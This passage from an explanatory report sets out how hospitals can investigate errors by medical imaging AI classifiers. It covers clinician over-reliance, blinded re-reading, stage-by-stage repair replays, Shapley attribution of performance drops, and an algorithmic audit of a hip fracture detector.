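None of this means that hospitals would do better without clinicians, who have information that the network can't get from one film. An opacity that has looked the same for two years is probably a scar. If a patient has swollen legs and no fever, the haze on the film is more likely to come from heart failure than from pneumonia.

Correct advice also helps, as the standard model in Jabbour's study shows. Her figures allow a rough estimate of when the benefit outweighs the harm. Let *w* be the share of patients for whom a model is biased. With heatmaps, the average change in accuracy is

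4.4(1 − *w*) − 9.1*w*

This is positive when *w* is below about 0.33, or below about 0.20 without heatmaps. If patients aged 80 or over made up 15% of a hospital's cases, the biased pneumonia model would improve its doctors' average accuracy while making them much worse at diagnosing those patients. A hospital that checked only the average would conclude that clinician review was working. The estimate assumes that the study's effects carry over to the hospital, and the intervals around those effects are wide.

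Having information beyond the X-ray does not guarantee that clinicians will catch a model's error. The clinicians in Jabbour's study had the symptoms, examination findings and laboratory results, but were still less accurate when they used the biased models.

A vignette study may also exaggerate or understate the effect of wrong advice in a hospital. Participants know that no patient will suffer from their answers, and they usually can't examine anyone, order another test or ask a colleague. They also see many wrong outputs in a short time, since the advice in the experiments above was often wrong in a quarter or more of cases. Frequent errors might make readers more suspicious than they would be at work, where months of good advice could make them complacent. But doctors who use the same system every day may learn which of its flags to distrust. The experiments give strong evidence that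 wrong advice can mislead clinicians, but their percentages are a poor estimate of how often this happens in practice.

### Reviewing a suspected error

The doctor who made the original decision can describe what happened but can't repeat the reading without knowing the outcome. People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* also describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules. About 83% didn't notice an image of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, that researchers had inserted into the last scan. An opacity that looks obvious to a reviewer may likewise have been easy to miss for a doctor who was looking for something else.

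The investigator should therefore start with the system's logs, which may show what was on the screen and whether the doctor opened the film before or after the flag appeared. The next step is to recruit clinicians with similar experience who don't know the case, and mix the disputed film with others on which the classifier was right and wrong. The clinicians then take these steps for each film:

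1. Read the film without AI, using the history, laboratory results and earlier images that the original doctor had. Record the diagnosis, the degree of certainty and the treatment or further tests they would order.
2. Look at the flag and the score, and answer the same questions again. Anyone who changes an answer gives a reason.
3. Look at the saliency map or written explanation, and answer a third time.

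No one should reveal the reference diagnosis until after the last answer. The software should save every answer and its time, and prevent changes to earlier answers.

Baltay and colleagues recorded students' answers before and after showing them the AI output. The students' initial accuracy was 60.4% by the public labels, the same as in the session without AI, so asking for a first answer did not seem to affect performance. After seeing the output, the students changed 184 answers from wrong to right and 59 from right to wrong, counts that the final answers alone would not have shown.

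The investigator should record the diagnosis separately from the treatment. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with breast images, trainee radiologists received wrong risk estimates and changed the patient's management to follow them in 19.4% of the cases they had categorised correctly. The reason for a change also matters, because readers are using the output to check the film only if it prompts them to look again. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, another study of trainees, distinguishes readers who look again because the AI has pointed out something they missed from readers who simply trust the AI more than themselves.

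For a wrong output, the three diagnoses suggest different explanations:

| Without AI | After the flag or score | After the explanation | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The case is hard, and the AI may have made no difference |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The output misled the reader, and the explanation did not help |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The explanation exposed the error |
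| Right | Right | Wrong | The explanation made the wrong output convincing |

Suppose 12 clinicians review a film of heart failure that the classifier flagged as pneumonia. Without AI, nine correctly say that the patient doesn't have pneumonia. After seeing the flag, six of the nine change their minds, and nobody changes in the other direction. If the flag had no influence and changes were equally likely either way, all six changes would go the same way only about 3% of the time. The original doctor's mistake looks like a common response to the flag, so retraining that one doctor is unlikely to solve the problem. If only three of the 12 had been right without AI, the mistake would more likely be due to the film.

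Clinicians can change their answers on a second reading even without new information, so some should repeat the reading with no AI output as a control. The procedure may also underestimate over-reliance on the AI, because committing to a diagnosis first can make people think harder. In the hospital, doctors may see the AI's flag as soon as they open the X-ray. If so, another group should read the cases with the flag visible from the start.

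The same procedure can detect cases where doctors relied too little on a classifier that was right. Doctors who have seen many false alarms may start to ignore correct flags, and a hospital could make this worse if it responds to one accident by telling staff to distrust the classifier.

### The legal risk of overruling AI

A doctor may follow an AI's flag without believing it, because ignoring it could be hard to defend in court. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports on simulated malpractice cases that Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues put to mock juries. When the AI had flagged a brain bleed that the radiologist missed on a CT scan, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient. When the AI had detected a lung cancer that the radiologist missed, 78.7% did. In both cases, jurors were less likely to side with the patient if the AI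 had agreed with the radiologist.

In these cases the AI was right and the radiologist was wrong, so the percentages don't show how a jury would treat a doctor who correctly rejected a false alarm. But a doctor deciding whether to overrule a flag doesn't yet know who is right. Ordering another scan may seem safer than trusting one's own reading, and Bernstein warns that this could lead to unnecessary tests. In the review procedure, such a doctor would keep the diagnosis "no pneumonia" after seeing the flag but add a CT scan or antibiotics, and better heatmaps would not change that decision.

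Fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they learned the AI's error rate. A hospital that measures and records how often its pneumonia flags are wrong may therefore make it easier for doctors to reject a flag. Bernstein's team also found that double-checking the AI's results could reduce the legal risk, if doctors have time. In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance.

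## Assigning the error to a stage: a worked investigation

An investigator may find several possible causes of an error, such as a decoding fault, a threshold from another hospital and doubtful training labels. Finding a fault does not show that it caused the error, because a fault can leave the output for a particular patient unchanged. An error arose at a stage if repairing that stage, with the others held fixed, would have changed the output.

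Repairing a stage means making it do what it was supposed to do. Without this standard, almost every miss would count as a training error, because a sufficiently better network would catch it. A repaired decoder applies the corrections in the file header, repaired labels match the patients, and a repaired threshold follows a rule that the hospital chose without looking at the disputed case. If the hospital could look at the case first, it could catch a known miss by lowering the threshold below the case's score.

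A replay holds the other stages fixed, but retraining requires developers to reset the threshold by the original rule, and its result varies with the random seed. A repair to the training data or training choices therefore counts as one that "would have changed the output" if the repaired version gets the film wrong in clearly fewer runs than the original.

### A miss with two faults

In an invented case, a classifier gives a film a score of 0.31, below the threshold of 0.40, so it doesn't flag the patient. Three radiologists who know nothing about the case see an opacity in the left lower lobe, and the patient's record confirms pneumonia. Rerunning the film through the deployed components gives 0.31 again.

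The investigator finds two faults. First, the hospital's software ignores a look-up table in the DICOM file. With correct decoding, the film scores 0.38. Second, the threshold came from the vendor's test hospital. Applying the same rule for choosing a threshold to other, correctly decoded local films gives a threshold of 0.35.

| | Threshold 0.40 | Threshold 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty decoding, score 0.31 | No flag | No flag |
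| Correct decoding, score 0.38 | No flag | Flag |

The classifier detects the pneumonia only after the investigator repairs both components. Each fault was enough to cause the miss by itself, so repairing only one leaves the output wrong. An investigator who tests one repair at a time would therefore wrongly conclude that neither component was at fault.

Working backwards from the fully repaired system exposes the problem, because putting back either fault brings back the miss. But this reverse test can also fail. If the film had scored 0.36 as deployed and 0.41 with correct decoding, either repair alone would have been enough. Putting back one fault would then not bring back the miss, so the investigator would clear both components.

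The safest approach is to try every combination of repairs and record the smallest sets that correct the output. The original case has one such set, which contains both repairs. The variant has two, with one repair each. We can then extend the definition to cover joint causes: a stage contributed to the error if its repair is in one of these sets.

Decoding and the threshold are both part of deployment. Repairing that whole stage would have changed the output, so the original definition correctly assigns the miss to deployment. The definition would fail if the faults lay in different stages, for example if retraining on corrected labels had caused the rise to 0.38.

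It also helps to record how far a film's score is from the threshold, not only whether the film is flagged. On the logit scale, this film fell 0.39 short. Correct decoding raises its logit by 0.31, and the local threshold is 0.21 lower. Each repair therefore brings the film closer to being flagged, but neither is enough alone.

A computer can replay all 32 combinations of repairs to the five deployment components in minutes. Two suspected faults in the data or training give only four combinations, but ten runs of each would mean training 40 networks. It therefore makes sense to test deployment first. If the deployment repairs correct the output, the investigator knows that they mattered, although a training fault may also have contributed.

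The order of the actual repairs matters too. If the hospital tunes the threshold while the decoder is still faulty, it may choose a value like 0.28 because many films score too low. That threshold would flag this patient, but repairing the decoder later will raise the scores and cause more false alarms.

### Dividing the credit over many patients

A hospital with many missed cases may want to know how much each fault contributed overall. Suppose it replays the films of 100 pneumonia patients and gets these sensitivities:

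| Repairs | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
| None | 0.55 |
| Decoding | 0.70 |
| Threshold | 0.65 |
| Both | 0.78 |

Repairing the decoding adds 0.15 if it is done first and 0.13 if it is done after repairing the threshold. Its Shapley value, the measure of credit that SHAP also uses, is the average of the two, 0.14. Repairing the threshold adds 0.10 if it is done first and 0.08 if it is done second, so its Shapley value is 0.09. The two Shapley values add up to the total improvement of 0.23.

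The four sensitivities do not show how many patients resemble the one in the worked case. If no repair loses a patient whom the system already flagged, this is one breakdown that fits:

| Patients | Number | Credit to decoding | Credit to threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged without repairs | 55 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the decoding repair needed | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Only the threshold repair needed | 4 | 0 | 4 |
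| Either repair enough | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Both repairs needed | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Missed despite both repairs | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 14 | 9 |

Shapley values split the credit equally between the two repairs whether a patient needs both or either one would do. The difference matters to the hospital because making only one repair helps all six patients in the "either" row and none of the four in the "both" row. A report should therefore give the results for each combination of repairs along with the credits.

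The ranking of the two faults is also uncertain, because it depends on the nine patients who need only the decoding repair and the four who need only the threshold repair. If the repairs were equally effective, a split at least that uneven would occur about 27% of the time. The hospital should repeat the calculation for specificity, where the lower threshold will probably get negative credit because it adds false alarms. It also still has to explain the 22 patients whom the repaired system misses.

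The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of components. *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (2024) describes an alternative that changes the components in one fixed order, from causes to effects. For five components whose effects have to be estimated statistically, this takes four estimates instead of 32. Decoding comes before the threshold, so it would be credited with 0.15 and the threshold with 0.08. However, this credit no longer accounts for what each repair would do in other combinations.

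### Attributing a drop in performance to changes in the data

A hospital can rerun its software, but it can't repeat past patient visits under different conditions, so it needs a statistical estimate of how much of a drop in performance comes from older patients or a new scanner.

The approach starts from a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to their direct effects. In *Why did the distribution change?*, Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021) use the graph to write the distribution of all the variables as a product:

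*P*(*X*₁, …, *X*ₙ) = Πⱼ *P*(*X*ⱼ | direct causes of *X*ⱼ)

Each factor is called a causal mechanism. One factor might describe the patients' ages, and another how a film looks given the patient and the scanner. If two datasets differ, at least one mechanism must have changed. The method replaces the old mechanisms with the new ones, one at a time, and measures how much a quantity, such as the average outcome, changes at each step. The effect of replacing a mechanism depends on which others have already been replaced, so the method averages each mechanism's effect over all orders, which gives Shapley values.

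In simulations where the true credits were known, the estimates were close to the truth when the statistical model had the right form. A more flexible model gave larger errors, especially for large changes. Budhathoki and colleagues warn that two samples from the same population never match exactly, so a mechanism that did not change can receive credit by chance. They therefore test whether each mechanism changed before assigning credit. Their real-data example used US incomes, not medical data. *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (2026) builds on this method and also needs a correct graph.

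A large change in the data may not affect a particular classifier at all. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, therefore share out the change in the model's performance instead. To estimate performance after only some mechanisms have changed, they apply importance weighting to the old labelled cases, with weights from classifiers trained to tell old cases from new. The method rests on three assumptions:

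- The causal graph is known, and the data include every variable in it.
- The mechanisms can change independently of each other.
- Anything that occurs in the new data could also have occurred in the old data.

The attribution can depend on the causal graph. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the averages of a label *Y* and a feature *X* both rise, and a model's error grows by the same amount whichever causes the other. All of that growth should be attributed to the change in whichever variable is the cause, but observational data generally can't establish which graph is right.

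In a causal graph for chest X-rays, the direction of the arrow between the film and the label depends on the reference standard. If the label is a diagnosis based on cultures and the course of the illness, the arrow runs from the label to the film, because pneumonia causes the opacity. The arrow is reversed if radiologists assign the label by looking at the film. Changing the reference standard may therefore mean changing the graph.

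Statistical attribution cannot handle some ordinary software faults because they violate the third assumption. If a hospital feeds the network films with an inverted greyscale and the old data contain none, no weighting of the old films can reproduce them. A replay avoids this problem because it produces the corrected image directly. Statistical attribution is more useful for changes in patients, because the hospital then has no component to swap.

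### What attribution has found in medical images

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on microscope images of lymph node tissue from five hospitals. They trained a simple tumour classifier on each hospital's images and tested it on images from the other four. The method attributed most of the loss of accuracy to changes in the images, and little to changes in how images related to labels. This agrees with earlier evidence that adapting a network to a new hospital's images helps on this dataset, but nobody knows how much of the loss each kind of change actually caused.

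The researchers tested a repair on a different model, which used patient records to predict deaths in intensive care. They trained it on data from hospitals in the Midwestern United States, after removing some of the older patients, and tested it on data from the South. The method attributed 29.5% of the rise in the Brier score to age. Adding older Midwestern patients to the training data then reduced the performance gap by 36.6%, and worked better than retraining on the few available Southern cases. This result supports the attribution, although the researchers had introduced the age difference themselves.

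The most relevant evidence for chest X-rays comes from Wu, Wu and Zou (2021), *Explaining medical AI performance disparities across sites with confounder Shapley value analysis*. They trained DenseNet-121 networks to detect pneumothorax at the NIH, Stanford and Boston, and tested each at the other two sites. They then resampled the new site's films to match the original site in X-ray view, other findings, age, sex and image shape, and used Shapley values to divide the AUROC this recovered among these factors. The table omits age, sex and image shape, each of which accounted for at most 0.005.

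| Trained at | Tested at | Drop in AUROC | Due to view | Due to other findings | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | Boston | 0.147 | 0.053 | 0.028 | 0.059 |
| NIH | Stanford | 0.135 | 0.034 | 0.006 | 0.094 |
| Boston | Stanford | 0.059 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.058 |
| Boston | NIH | 0.051 | 0.000 | 0.016 | 0.034 |
| Stanford | NIH | 0.045 | 0.000 | 0.016 | 0.029 |
| Stanford | Boston | 0.032 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.031 |

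On average, the method explained 27% of the drop. It explained the most, 60%, for the network trained at the NIH and tested in Boston, and almost nothing between Stanford and Boston. View mattered only for the network trained at the NIH. A likely reason is that the NIH collection has only frontal films, while the other two also include side-on films.

Wu and colleagues could match only the properties that all three collections recorded, so the effects of scanner settings and labelling errors remain in the unexplained part. Matching films on view also changes how ill the patients are, so the explained part is not purely causal.

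In *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effect of different annotators from that of different scanners. Their networks outlined multiple sclerosis lesions on brain scans from 53 patients. When the annotator changed, the method attributed an average loss of 7.4% in overlap to annotation and 1.6% to the images. When the imaging centre changed, it attributed 6.5% to the images and 2.6% to annotation.

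The averages are in the expected direction, but individual comparisons vary widely. The 7.4% has a spread of 8.9 percentage points and the 6.5% a spread of 9.1, so the method could easily give the wrong answer for a single pair of hospitals. Gordaliza and colleagues call for tests on artificial data where the true causes are known. For now, statistical attribution can help a hospital choose which repair to try first, but it shouldn't be the only evidence against a vendor or a scanner.

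### From signs to remedies

The table lists what an investigator might observe, the likely explanation, and how to confirm it. Several rows can apply to the same film.

| Observed sign | Likely stage | Confirming test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's input looks wrong, or the score differs from the developers' | Deployment: image handling | Replay with only the image handling corrected | Repair the software and rescore the affected films |
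| The score is as intended, and the local AUROC is close to the developers' | Deployment: threshold | Apply a threshold chosen on other local films | Adopt the local threshold and monitor false alarms |
| More of the flags are wrong, but sensitivity and specificity are unchanged | Deployment: lower prevalence | Establish the diagnosis in a random sample of patients | Recalibrate the scores |
| The AUROC has fallen for films from a new machine | Deployment: scanner | Compare similar patients on the old and new machines | Standardise the images, or retrain with films from the new machine |
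| The errors resemble mistakes in the training labels | Training data: labels | Re-read a sample, then retrain on corrected labels | Correct the labels |
| The errors cluster in a kind of patient who is rare in the training data | Training data: coverage | Add such films, and compare with adding as many ordinary ones | Collect more films of this kind |
| The score rises with a tube or marker, whether or not the patient has the disease | Training data: shortcut | Edit the feature out of new films, then retrain without the link | Balance or reweight the training data |
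| Most networks trained with the original recipe miss the film, but few do after one choice changes | Training: that choice | Repeat with several seeds and check new patients | Change the recipe |
| Networks that differ only in their seed disagree about the film | Training: chance | Train more networks with new seeds | Average several networks |
| Only a combination of repairs corrects the output | Joint cause | Replay or retrain every combination | Make all the repairs in the set |
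| The patient had pneumonia, but a blinded panel sees no opacity on the original film | None: the image did not show the disease | A second panel, with the film mixed among others | Use another test, such as CT |
| No available repair corrects the output, or the tests conflict | Cause not determined | List the tests that are still missing | Limit use for similar patients and keep the case for future tests |

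Each sign in the table is only a reason to run the test beside it. For example, *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that networks for detecting pneumothorax had consistently higher confidence on films with chest drains, in both men and women and in films labelled positive or negative. Patients with drains may also differ in other ways, so the table includes both an edit and retraining.

Choosing a remedy from the sign alone can waste effort. Roschewitz and colleagues point out that methods that make films from different scanners look alike can fix a scanner problem but will fail if only the prevalence has changed.

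The remedy needs to be tested separately on new patients. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (2025) describes software that audits a model, recommends changes to its training and audits the retrained version. In a test on tissue slides, the retrained model did better at a hospital that had supplied no training data. This improvement doesn't prove that the first audit found the cause of the errors, because more varied training images can help whatever the original fault was.

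### When the investigation names no stage

The conclusion that the image did not show the disease is convenient for everyone involved, because it means neither the vendor nor the hospital is to blame. Reviewers should therefore reach it only through the full procedure for disputed cases, with a blinded panel and a separate review of the patient's record. If an opacity disappears only when the software shrinks the image, the conclusion is wrong, and the developers' choice of resolution becomes the suspected cause.

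Repairing the classifier is unlikely to help when the film is truly normal, but the hospital may still be able to improve how the result is worded. If the screen shows "no pneumonia", a doctor may take this as ruling out the disease. "No opacity detected" is more accurate and leaves room for a CT scan when symptoms suggest an infection.

"Cause not determined" is different from "no fault found". The investigator should list each component as repaired without effect, untested, or impossible to test. Suppose the patient in the worked case had remained unflagged even with correct decoding and a local threshold, and the vendor had refused to retrain the network. The investigator could then report that these two repairs were not enough and that the training data and training choices remain untested, but couldn't conclude that they were at fault just because nothing else was left.

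### The medical algorithmic audit

An investigation of one patient starts from an error that someone noticed. Hospitals also need to look for errors that nobody has noticed yet. The medical algorithmic audit, published by Xiaoxuan Liu and colleagues in 2022, provides a procedure for this. It also appears in a doctoral thesis by one of its designers, Oakden-Rayner (2021), *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design*. It adapts a general framework for auditing AI and has five steps:

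1. Scoping: state what the system is for, who will use it, and how it should improve care.
2. Mapping: trace the data through the system and the patient through the hospital, and list what could go wrong.
3. Artifact collection: gather the system itself, descriptions of its training and test data, a diagram of the data flow, and earlier evaluations.
4. Testing: review the errors one by one, compare subgroups of patients, and try to provoke failures.
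5. Reflection: decide what to do about the risks, and share the findings.

The mapping step uses failure modes and effects analysis, a method from engineering. The auditors rate each possible failure by how severe it would be, how often it might occur and how easily staff would detect it, then combine the ratings into one number. The designers warn that this number ranks the risks but does not measure safety.

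In the last step, developers can retrain the model, move its threshold or change the instructions for use. A hospital can add human checks, stop using the system for some patients, or withdraw it. The designers also recommend agreeing, before the system is in use, on a minimum performance below which the hospital switches it off, because such decisions are harder to make later.

The audit counts a correct output as an error if the system clearly reached it for a bad reason, such as calling a skin lesion cancerous because a surgeon had marked the skin around it. A pneumonia flag that depends on a breathing tube would also be an error, even if the patient had pneumonia.

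### An audit of a hip fracture detector

Oakden-Rayner and collaborators applied the audit to a network that detects hip fractures on X-rays. On 400 images from the Royal Adelaide Hospital, half of them with fractures, the network's AUROC was 0.994, compared with 0.969 for five radiologists. At a threshold of 0.62, which the team had chosen on separate development data, its sensitivity was 95.5% and its specificity was 99.5%.

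Oakden-Rayner and collaborators then tested the network on 81 images from Stanford. The AUROC was still 0.98, but sensitivity fell to 75.0%. To restore it to 97.4%, they had to lower the threshold to 0.0001, which reduced specificity from 100% to 87.8%. They had no reasonable explanation for this.

The threshold is the likely fault according to the table above, because the network still ranked the images well. But this explains only why the network missed the fractures, not why their scores were so low. The new threshold is 9.7 lower than the old one on the logit scale. Image handling, the patients or the type of fracture could be responsible, and replaying the images with different handling would be a natural next test. The hospital can have good evidence for a remedy without knowing what caused the change. The new threshold also needs testing on other patients, because the team chose it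 on the same 81 images.

The planned comparisons by age, sex and type of fracture showed no unusual weakness. But a radiologist who looked through the ten errors among the 400 Adelaide images noticed several abnormal bones. The team then searched all 400 images and found six with Paget's disease, which disturbs bone growth, or a severely deformed hip joint. The network had been wrong on three of these six, compared with 2.5% of all 400.

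Six images are too few to estimate an error rate, and the radiologist chose the group after seeing the errors, so the finding needs to be confirmed in new patients. The audit recommended monitoring such cases and, if the weakness proved real, excluding them from the system's intended use.

One missed fracture remained puzzling because it was badly displaced and a person would be unlikely to overlook it. The saliency maps suggested that the network follows a curve along the inner edge of the hip, and the displaced pieces formed a similar curve. The team called this explanation speculative. Editing the image to break the false curve could test it. Until then, the right entry is "cause not determined".

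The hip audit shows that examining errors one at a time can reveal weaknesses that an excellent AUROC does not reflect. It is less useful for establishing causes, because most of its tests compare groups of images and do not repair anything. Some of the auditors had also developed the network, and only one radiologist reviewed the errors, so an independent team might have noticed other patterns.

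### Records an investigation needs

In the worked case, the investigator could find the decoding fault only because the hospital had kept the original DICOM file. A copy of the processed image would have reproduced the score of 0.31 forever. For each film, a hospital should keep:

- The original image file with its full header, and the exact pixels that entered the network.
- The versions of the model, the image-handling software and the libraries they use, with copies that can still run.
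- The score at full precision, and the threshold in force at the time. A score rounded to two decimals can fall on the wrong side of the threshold.
- What the screen displayed, including any saliency map, and when it appeared.
- What the clinician did: when they opened the film, the diagnosis before and after seeing the output if they recorded both, and the treatment or further tests they ordered.
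- Later evidence about the patient, such as CT scans, cultures and the final diagnosis, with dates.

The hospital also needs a log of changes to the whole system. Leest and colleagues describe how companies trace a fault to the step that introduced it by using lineage, a record of the sources and processing steps behind each input. With such a log, the hospital could find that the misses began on the day a software update changed the decoder. The log should include films that the system rejected, because a patient whose film never reached the network also gets no flag.

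Records are of little use if nobody can run the system on them. Vendors rarely give hospitals the network's weights, but the audit's designers argue that most of the benefit comes from submitting new images and receiving the outputs. This is enough to test different decoding, crops and edits, but not the training data or training choices. A hospital that wants to test those too should have the purchase contract require the vendor to help with retraining tests.
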